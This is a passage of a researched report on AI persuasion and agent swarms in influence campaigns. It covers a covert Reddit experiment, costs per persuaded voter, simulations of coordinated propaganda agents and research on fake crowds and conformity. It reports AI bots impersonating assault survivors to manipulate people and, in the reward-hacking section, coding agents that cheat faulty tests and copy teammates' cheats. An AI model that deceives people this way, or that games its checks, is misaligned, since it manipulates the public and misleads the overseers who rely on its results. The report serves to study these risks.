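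The team's AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short summary of the experiment, gives results for the 478 posts that had not since been deleted. An AI that saw only the post earned a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% for a version that also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their posting history. It was 9% for a third version, trained on comments that had earned deltas before, and 3% for human comments.

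The similar results of 17% and 18% are good evidence that personalisation added little, because the researchers assigned posts to the versions at random. Personalisation also had a small effect in the British survey experiments. The comparison with humans is weaker evidence, because people choose which posts to answer and the human average includes hasty comments as well as careful ones. The team partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual regulars, and the personalised version did better than about 99% of them.

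More than half of the posts also dropped out of the analysis. If people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had persuaded them, the AI's reported success rates are too high. The experiment shows that AI can persuade unpaid people who don't know they are talking to a machine. But everyone on the forum had asked for counterarguments, which most people on social media have not done, so the AI had close to an ideal audience.

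The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators called the project "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company issued formal legal demands.

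The researchers replied that the benefits outweighed the risks, that the study had ethics approval, and that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university initially stood by that approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

The team then decided not to publish, so the results are known only from the summary. The moderators had feared that publication would encourage more such experiments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The university also promised stricter reviews, including that its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities beforehand (Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*).

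Covert persuasion is hard to study ethically. If researchers warn a forum about bots, its members will look out for them, and the experiment will no longer measure what a real operation could do. Velez and colleagues did obtain consent and accepted some loss of realism. That seems the better choice, particularly when an experiment involves impersonating victims of sexual assault.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

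A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when users raise politics themselves. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) provides the most direct survey evidence on how many do. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. About half of adults use chatbots at all.

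Most of that 8% wanted facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of them looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Adults under 50 were more likely than older people to use chatbots for election information (11% compared with 4%).

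Surveys that ask broader questions find higher use. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in April. About 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% did at least occasionally. But 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

Company data measure the share of conversations rather than the share of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of American conversations, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. An independent analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, used a narrower definition of politics and classified about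 half a percent of conversations as political. Of those, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

These shares rise around elections. The same analysis estimated that holding a primary in May raised the share of political conversations in a state by about 20%. On Election Day in November, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is about ten times the September figure. The field experiment ended in September, so it missed this peak.

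Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted chatbot could have a larger effect in these contests than the field experiment suggests, because the user has asked for its view, may know little about the choice and might vote before the effect fades. No experiment has tested this directly. A chatbot can also influence voters without hidden instructions. Just before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

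### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay to bring people to one. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost in a 2026 *Journal of Experimental Political Science* paper. In their first experiment, a three-minute video and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later, and the researchers used this lasting effect to calculate costs. If 5 people in 100 stay persuaded, a campaign needs 20 conversations for each persuaded voter.

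They then tried different ways of finding people who would talk to a chatbot.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, they estimated that a campaign using YouTube video ads would pay $100 per persuaded voter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives nearly the same figures in its summary of the published paper, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

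This comparison probably makes chatbots look cheaper relative to video advertisements than they are. An advertisement seen on YouTube should persuade less than a video that a paid participant must watch closely, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. At 1%, a campaign needs 2,000 views at five cents each, or $100, to persuade one voter, compared with about 143 views, or roughly $7, at 14%.

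The researchers did not make this reduction for the chatbot, and acknowledged that this might overstate its effect. In their transcripts, people who came through Meta's advertisements were a worse audience for persuasion than Prolific's participants. Newer models might narrow the gap between $7 and $48. In the later trial by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video, but that advantage is far too small to close the gap.

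Finding enough people is also difficult. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield around 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults and worked equally well, it would produce about 57,000 votes nationwide.

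### From effects to votes

A small effect on many people can move more votes than a large effect on a few. The number of votes moved is the number of people reached, multiplied by the effect on each person and by the share of that effect that remains on polling day. If 10 million people vote on a ballot measure and 2% of them have an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, an effect of 21 points would move 42,000 votes. If 5 million use a chatbot with hidden instructions, a true effect of 1 point would move 50,000.

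| Assumptions | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| Open conversation with 2% of voters, 21-point effect | 42,000 |
| The same, at either end of the confidence interval | 34,000 to 50,000 |
| The same, five weeks before the vote, with 5/13 of the effect remaining | 16,000 |
| Open conversation with 0.9% of voters, 21-point effect | 19,000 |
| Open conversation with 2% of voters, 4-point effect | 8,000 |
| Covert persuasion of 5 million users, 1-point effect | 50,000 |
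| The same, at either end of the confidence interval | 80,000 in the wrong direction to 185,000 in the right one |

For open persuasion, the doubtful number is the 2% of voters who would have a conversation with the AI. At the response rate of the Meta advertisement, a campaign would have to show it to more than 22 million people to get 200,000 conversations, and only 10 million people are voting. The owner of a popular chatbot could get 200,000 conversations more easily, because people already use it. The 4-point effect in the table is illustrative, for a contest in which voters hold firmer opinions than they do about UBI.

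Covert persuasion would also be hard to deliver to enough people. Only about half of American adults use any chatbot, so reaching 5 million of the 10 million voters would mean controlling nearly all of the chatbots they use. Those users would also need to be about as active as people who were paid to hold ten conversations a week. The experiment's average effect already includes people who never encountered the argument, so it needs no separate adjustment for them. It also accounts for some fading, since many participants had last seen the argument days or weeks before the final survey.

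Both calculations probably overstate the gain for a campaign that wants one particular result. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each participant's existing view. A campaign for UBI would also reach people who already support it, and it would not change their votes.

The estimate of 50,000 votes is also far less certain than the estimate of 42,000, because the experiment was too small to measure a 1-point effect. Narrowing the confidence interval to half a point on either side would take about 28 times as many participants, or roughly 70,000 people completing the final survey.

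## Can AI agents coordinate a campaign among themselves?

The chatbot experiments tested one persuader and one listener at a time. A campaign also needs somebody to choose the message, divide the work and notice when the message is failing. The Internet Research Agency used managers and a data analysis department for these jobs. Researchers have begun giving them to groups of AI agents in simulated social networks, and the agents coordinate easily, often with little instruction. It is much less clear whether their campaigns would persuade real people, because the audiences in these studies are also simulated.

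### The campaign cycle

A campaign run by agents would go through much the same cycle as one run by people. A person sets the goal. The agents study the audience, choose a message and divide the roles, so that some write posts while others reply to or share them. Software then counts the responses, and the agents compare results, revise the message or the roles, and start again.

A shared log lets every agent use what one of them has found, as when the agents in the bus fare example switched to complaining about late buses. But without feedback, the log would only show the agents what the others had posted, and they might settle on the most common argument instead of the best one.

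The feedback a campaign gets is also a poor measure of persuasion. Platforms count replies and shares, and people who already agree with a post are probably the most likely to share it. Agents that revise their message to win more shares could get better at pleasing supporters without changing anyone's mind.

### The University of Southern California simulation

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Southern California, tested how much agents need to know before they coordinate. The researchers built a simulated social network resembling X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users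 from the 2020 US election. Half of these users had views that fitted the campaign, and half opposed it.

Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, re-share or follow each other. The researchers ran it three times under each of three conditions:

- With a shared goal only, each operator knew what the campaign wanted but not who else was working on it.
- With knowledge of teammates, each operator also had a list of the other nine.
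- With deliberation, the operators had the list and also met in a private channel every five rounds. They reviewed how their posts had done and proposed three tactics each. Another agent ranked the proposals by how many operators had made them, and gave everyone the top five.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Knowledge of teammates | Deliberation and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that were of other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
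| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density (the share of possible links between operators that existed) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts on the network that used the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

The main finding is that operators coordinated nearly as much when given a list of their teammates as when they deliberated openly. Operators who had the list commented on and re-shared each other's posts more, and meetings barely increased either activity. This suggests that a swarm might not need a planner, or even private messages between its agents. The operators could see which of their teammates' posts were doing well and repeat them. One justified re-sharing a post by saying that it "has already gained engagement from several teammates".

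Much of the coordination did not even require a list. Operators who knew only the goal still chose each other's posts for 82% of their re-shares, compared with about 18% if they had picked at random from the other 49 agents. The hashtag, which only operators knew at first, probably helped them recognise posts that served the campaign.

Deliberation did affect what the operators spread. The list of teammates accounted for only 0.03 of the 0.07 rise in overlap between their re-shares, and for 5 of the 12 points by which use of the hashtag grew. The hashtag figures varied a lot between runs, but they fit the idea that a list is enough to make agents support each other, while deliberation helps them agree on content.

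The design may also have exaggerated the effect of the list in two ways. First, ten operators can have only 90 links among them, and about 80 already existed once they knew their teammates, so deliberation could add few more. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents, which makes this less of a concern. Second, Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the operators no explicit guidelines on coordination, but their appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Those instructions could have caused some of the increase.

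Better coordination had a modest effect on the simulated audience. Ordinary agents re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average when the operators had only a shared goal, and 1.19 times when the operators deliberated. The ordinary agents didn't comment more often, and the operators didn't reach a more varied audience.

### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong et al., 2026) simulates a whole campaign on a much larger scale. The audience members are agents called civilians. Operators post among them, posing as ordinary users, while a manager reads reports on the campaign and sends the operators guidance but never posts. The campaign moves through ten phases, from studying the audience and designing a message to amplifying it and assessing the results. It can return to an earlier phase if it has not met its goal.

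The researchers ran each simulation with and without the campaign, keeping the same civilians, platform and rules for measuring opinion. The run without the campaign is the control, so the campaign's effect is how much more beliefs shifted when the operators were present.

Researchers tested two campaigns, with 13 matched pairs of runs for each. Every run had 10,000 civilian agents, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 operator agents. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and the second lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the system could handle that many agents, so it provides no estimate of influence.

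These are small changes for an operation with one operator for every ten members of the public. The comparison also can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of volume, because the runs without the campaign had no operators. Runs with 1,000 operators posting the same message without a manager or a shared plan would have helped. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) came closer to isolating coordination. In that simulation, spreading a message across many sources had no reliable advantage over using one source when the audience's exposure was the same.

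### Why simulated beliefs are not evidence about people

The civilians in IO Factory don't weigh arguments as a person might. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is, and gives its confidence in that judgement. Software then calculates the change in the civilian's belief:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

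The effect of 0.13 depends partly on the update rate, which Olejnik and colleagues chose before the run. Doubling the rate would double the change from any given post, except at the ends of the scale. The researchers state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

In the USC simulation, a language model chose how each ordinary user responded, so the results are informative about people only if models respond as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 British participants for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then tried to predict each person's final view from the same comments and a profile of that person.

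When the models knew a participant's starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction, although they made large errors about individuals. Without that information, all six failed. The models also changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by less each time. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round starts from the slightly wrong opinions the last one produced. A simulation could therefore begin with accurate data about real people but become unrealistic after 50 rounds.

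In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the profiles of 341 people from an earlier experiment and showed the models the same peer opinions those people had seen. Eleven of the models followed the peers' opinions more closely than the people had.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind every agent in the USC simulation. It made the largest errors of the six models in the first study and was more conformist than people in the second. An audience that conforms too easily would exaggerate the power of a campaign, while one that shifts its views in small steps might understate it, so the results can't just be adjusted up or down. IO Factory has a related weakness because it relies on another model to judge what people would find convincing. All six models that Pohl and colleagues tested failed at this kind of judgement when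 asked to predict which comments would convince people.

The simulations are better evidence about the operators, because a real swarm would also run on language models. Experiments on how these models cooperate therefore test the kind of system a real campaign would use, even if an actual platform would be less orderly.

### How conduct spreads by imitation

The USC operators coordinated partly by copying what had worked for their teammates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming tasks instead of propaganda. Each agent received a problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass anyway, which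 is a form of reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading).

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours but not whether that code had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

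That comparison alone can't prove that agents copied their neighbours, because Vaid didn't randomly choose which agents would have cheating neighbours in the later rounds. An experiment that changed only the shared record provides stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. The record may have shown those agents a method that worked, as well as what the team would tolerate.

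Imitation among agents would be useful to someone running a campaign, but hard to control. Agents could copy a successful slogan without being told to, but they could also copy a shortcut that the operator had forbidden. If one agent in the bus fare campaign drew replies by inventing passenger figures, the others might start inventing them too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misconduct that seems to have spread between agents outside such experiments, though it is unclear how strongly it spread.

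Some agents resisted imitation, and the imitation didn't always last. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Imitation could also be less useful in a campaign than in these experiments, because copied code passes the test immediately, while a copied slogan may not work on a new audience.

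### Where agent teams fail

Adding agents improves results on some tasks and makes them much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same amount of computing for each. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, but up to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before. Teams whose agents worked separately, with no check on the results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator.

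Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar divide. A team of 45 agents did well at searching for software flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. But when teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours trying to build a fantasy game, every game was bad, whether or not the agents had fixed roles or a chief executive. Older models produced conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Some newer models avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, shared files and still got most of its work into the final product.

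Posting is more like searching for flaws than building a game, because a clumsy post from one account doesn't stop the other accounts from working. A campaign can probably tolerate more errors than a piece of software can.

In a campaign, agents that are supposed to look like unconnected strangers would give themselves away if they acted too much alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their first version of a project the same name. In another, several agents that were free to write anything gave their stories the same title. The USC operators' posts scored about 0.9 on a similarity scale, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents' posts. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

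Agents also agree too easily when they make decisions together. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 group discussions that ended in a wrong answer in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Agents had agreed too early in 71% of these discussions, compared with 20% of a sample of successful ones. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers, and further discussion often reinforced the mistake. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made groups more likely to suppress a correct minority. Even larger groups may not help. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that their tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or grew with group size.

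Agents sometimes fail to share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten agents that were told to maximise the group's earnings and could share information without penalty. Teams running on OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Several models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. These results qualify the USC finding, where cooperating meant little more than re-sharing a post that every agent could already see.

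Newer models are better at some aspects of coordination. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was split among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so splitting the information reduced accuracy even for the best group.

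These failures matter most to a campaign when the agents revise their message. A swarm that agreed too early on a weak slogan could still post it thousands of times. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, letting agents look up evidence cut failures on two sets of factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, a much larger improvement than adding agents or changing their roles. But a campaign's agents can't look up whether a slogan has changed anyone's mind, so they would have to infer it from replies and shares.

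## Can a fake crowd change what people think?

AI agents can act together easily enough, and an operator could use this to make them look like a crowd. A crowd influences people in two ways that a single good argument can't. First, people treat the agreement of others as evidence, which psychologists call informational influence. If everyone at a bus stop says the bus isn't coming, it probably isn't. Second, people take agreement as a guide to what is acceptable and go along with it to fit in or avoid trouble, which is called normative influence.

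### Why independence matters

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a rise in bus fares will pay for more buses, so the odds are even. Ten strangers say that it won't. They formed their views separately, and each is right about such things 60% of the time. Each stranger is therefore 1.5 times as likely to say "it won't" when that is true as when it is false (60% divided by 40%), so each answer multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten answers multiply them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the reader should now be about 98% sure that the rise won't pay for more buses.

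If one operator wrote all ten posts, the reader has heard from only one source. If that operator is also right 60% of the time and posts sincerely, the odds are multiplied by 1.5, and the reader should be 60% sure. That is the most confidence the ten posts can justify. An operator whose job is to oppose the fare rise would have posted the same thing whatever the truth was, so the posts would give the reader no evidence.

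The posts don't have to be false to mislead readers. The operator could find ten real delays in the timetable records and have each persona report one. Every post would pass a fact-check, but readers would wrongly conclude that ten people had noticed the problem on their own.

People in real crowds are rarely fully independent either. Neighbours read the same newspaper and talk to each other, so agreement among ten real people usually shifts the odds by a factor of less than 58. Schroeder and colleagues worry that AI swarms would weaken this independence further. The "wisdom of crowds", in which a group's combined judgement beats that of experts, depends on people judging separately. People who believe in a fabricated consensus may also repeat it, which adds real supporters to it.

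### Conformity and tipping points

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the group, all of them secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) puts the figure at 32%, and *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) puts it at 37%. Because the right answer was obvious, many of those who went along were probably trying to fit in. But participants resisted the group most of the time. People can often find an ally on an open forum, and *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that even one ally makes resisting easier.

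A fake crowd can also change what people say without changing what they think. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites research suggesting that astroturfing can deter people from posting views that contradict an apparent majority. Their silence would make the fake majority look larger.

A fake crowd may not need to be a majority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members worked in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They never saw what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

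In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up 25–31%, and at least 72% of the other members adopted the name. In one case, a failed attempt and a successful one differed by a single confederate.

Most of this happens because people choose the name most likely to match, judging by their last dozen or so partners. Below the tipping point, they meet the new name too rarely for switching to be worthwhile. Above it, some people switch, which gives everyone else more reason to switch.

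To make up 25% of a group, an operator needs one fake member for every three real ones. That means 10 personas in a neighbourhood group of 30 real people, or 10,000 in a forum of 30,000. Agents that post day and night could supply a quarter of a forum's comments from far fewer accounts, but the experiment didn't test whether that would have the same effect, because everyone in it took part equally.

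Centola and colleagues caution that 25% is not universal, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Their participants had no reason to care what a face was called and lost money by holding out, whereas people care about their views on immigration and don't lose money by keeping them. The result is probably a better guide to slang, hashtags and what a group considers acceptable to say than to views like these. Centola and colleagues suggest applying it to standards of civility online and to covert government commenters on Chinese social media.

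A newer experiment mixed people with AI agents and found a less tidy pattern. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had participants describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. After each round, they saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of agents in the group:

- At one in eight, the agents mostly followed the people, and the group agreed 8% more than an all-human group did.
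- At a third, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs, but agreement was 23% lower than in the all-human group.
- At three-quarters, agreement was high again, but the group now described the shape as the agents did, listing triangles and squares where people had seen things like a sitting rabbit.

In most versions, the agents weren't told to push their own descriptions. But they all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, which gave them some of the advantages of coordination without any planning. When the researchers told agents that made up a third of a group to stick to their own descriptions, the agents had more than twice as much influence on the group's ideas relative to its wording, but the group agreed even less. In Centola's groups, a stubborn minority of that size won over the rest. The results may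 differ because names either match or don't, whereas descriptions can partly overlap.

People at first resisted descriptions from partners they took to be AI. They gave in gradually as those descriptions became the group's norm.

### Does the number of voices add anything?

One persona could make every argument, so a crowd is worth creating only if the same arguments are more persuasive coming from several voices. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this by having 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments and their order were the same each time, and groups of agents divided them up.

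When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away. More people felt pressure to agree with five agents (20%) than with three (12%) or one (3%), and one participant compared the five to "a high school clique". However, five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did.

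Participants felt more pressure from the extra agents but did not treat them as extra evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, which is sensible because repeated posts from one source add little evidence. They also suggest that five agents all disagreeing with a participant may have felt pushy enough to provoke resistance. These explanations are tentative, because each version of the experiment had only about 30 participants and the advantage of three agents appeared on just one of the two topics. A host agent also pointed out that the other agents agreed with each other, which would not happen in a real forum.

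Other experiments also found that several AI systems sometimes had more effect than one. In *The More, the Stronger*, five agents shifted people's opinions of two paintings more than one agent did. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. People relied too heavily on advisers that all agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

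Lee and Lee found that the effect of a fake crowd depends on the type of question. In their experiment, 127 people talked with three AI agents about a factual question, such as whether koalas are bears, and a question of values or preference, such as whether customers must always tip. On factual questions, people's answers had moved further by the later rounds when all three agents opposed them than when only one did. On questions of values or preference, the number of opposing agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, a fake crowd could make a false claim look true more easily than it could change someone's values.

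A swarm could also use personas that start out sceptical and then appear to be won over. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that watching an AI agent being persuaded can lead people to conform. But when Lee and Lee had a lone dissenting agent gradually convert the other two, people's answers to factual questions moved less than when all three agents dissented from the start. Abrupt reversals sometimes made the agents less credible.

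Most of these participants knew they were dealing with AI, so they had reason to doubt that the voices were independent. A crowd that hid its use of AI might be more persuasive. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) came closer to testing such a crowd in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*. They showed 176 Americans political news stories on what looked like a forum shared with other participants. Everyone saw three comments written by people. Some also saw three AI-written comments, or three AI-written replies, arguing that a true story was false or that a false one was true.

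Both kinds of AI message made people worse at telling true stories from false ones, mainly when a story conflicted with their politics. They also made people less willing to share true stories, but no more willing to share false ones. The experiment can't show whether three AI voices work better than one, because no participant saw only one. The effects may have come entirely from the arguments in the comments.

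None of these experiments compared one hidden persona with several making the same arguments, which would best test what a fake crowd adds. There is some evidence that three voices influence people more than one, but little evidence that five influence them more than three.

### Getting the crowd in front of people

If a few voices are enough to influence one reader, an operator with thousands of accounts would gain more by using them to reach more readers. Truong, Lou, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer and colleagues simulated several ways of doing this in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019, final version 2024). They copied the follower links between 10,006 real Twitter accounts and added about 500 fake accounts.

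Each simulated user has a feed of 15 recent messages, and either posts something new or re-shares a message from the feed. The chance of re-sharing a particular message is proportional to:

appeal × number of times friends have shared it × recency

Each message also has a quality score from 0 to 1, and the fake accounts post only messages that score 0. The researchers measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds and compared it with the average in a network that had no fake accounts.

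| Tactic | Quality of real users' feeds, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|
| Infiltration (each real user has a 10% chance of following each fake account) | Less than 50% |
| Flooding (fake accounts' content gets 32 times the exposure) | Less than 70% |
| Deception (every fake message has the maximum appeal) | About 70% |
| All three together | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage, but the comparison with flooding and deception isn't quite even. With 500 fake accounts and a 10% chance of following each one, a typical user follows about 50 of them, alongside about 180 real accounts. The separate tests of flooding and deception used a 1% chance, or about five fake accounts per user. It would be hard to get ordinary people to follow 50 fake accounts each.

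Targeting influential users did less damage than targeting users at random. Average quality across the network was higher when the fake accounts' followers were mostly people with large followings, because poor messages piled up in a few feeds, where they competed with each other, and most users saw fewer of them. Targeting one political side also did less damage overall, although the targeted users were worse off. An operator who cares about only one community might still prefer to concentrate on it.

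The simulated users have no opinions, so the model shows what people might see but not what they would believe. In an article republished by Stuff, Menczer argues that a swarm that infiltrates a group can create the illusion of broad agreement, which can make radical ideas seem mainstream even after someone has debunked the individual claims. The research on conformity makes this plausible, but the simulation didn't test it.

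### Reasons for doubt

People may not care much what strangers on the internet think. Asch's participants sat in a room with the group, while someone reading a forum can close the page. In a longer version of their January article, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments find "modest, if any, attitude shifts" from online manipulation. But the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Lee and Lee, like the one-to-one chatbot trials, were too short to test the influence of a persona that people had come to know.

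Platforms also decide what people see, so a thousand fake accounts will have little influence if their posts rank too low for anyone to notice. Ranking systems that reward engagement would help a swarm, since its agents can like each other's posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm's effects to weaken where platforms reduce those rewards. They think platforms will have a commercial reason to intervene if users start leaving, but will probably aim to keep people engaged rather than to remove every fake account.

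People may also learn to distrust apparent agreement online. If everyone assumes that a crowd of unknown accounts is fake, such crowds will stop influencing opinion, even when they are made up of real people.

### Distrust as a harm

A small amount of suspicion can destroy most of the value of real agreement. Ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time will all support a true claim only about 6 times in 1,000, because they usually disagree among themselves. An operator can produce ten matching posts every time. Suppose that 1 in 100 groups of ten is fake and would support the claim whether or not it was true. The shift in the odds when all ten agree is then:

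(0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.01) ≈ 1.6

The figure would be 58 without the fake groups. Ten real residents complaining about the buses would lose nearly all their power to convince a careful stranger, even though 99% of groups are honest. The loss would be smaller if people were right more often, since honest groups would then agree more often too.

This loss would mostly affect people whose only influence is their numbers. Residents who oppose a fare rise often need a crowd of strangers to get attention, while a minister or a celebrity can get it without one. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users and ranking systems may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame when unknown accounts lose credibility. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author of the January article, said in the University of British Columbia's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) that this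 could "make it harder for grassroots messages to break through".

Distrust also gives people an easy way to dismiss their critics. A bus company could call real complaints the work of a swarm, and residents would struggle to prove otherwise. The same doubt could spread to petitions and public consultations. Schroeder and colleagues say some operators may even welcome exposure, because discovering a fake crowd can cause as much confusion as a successful deception.

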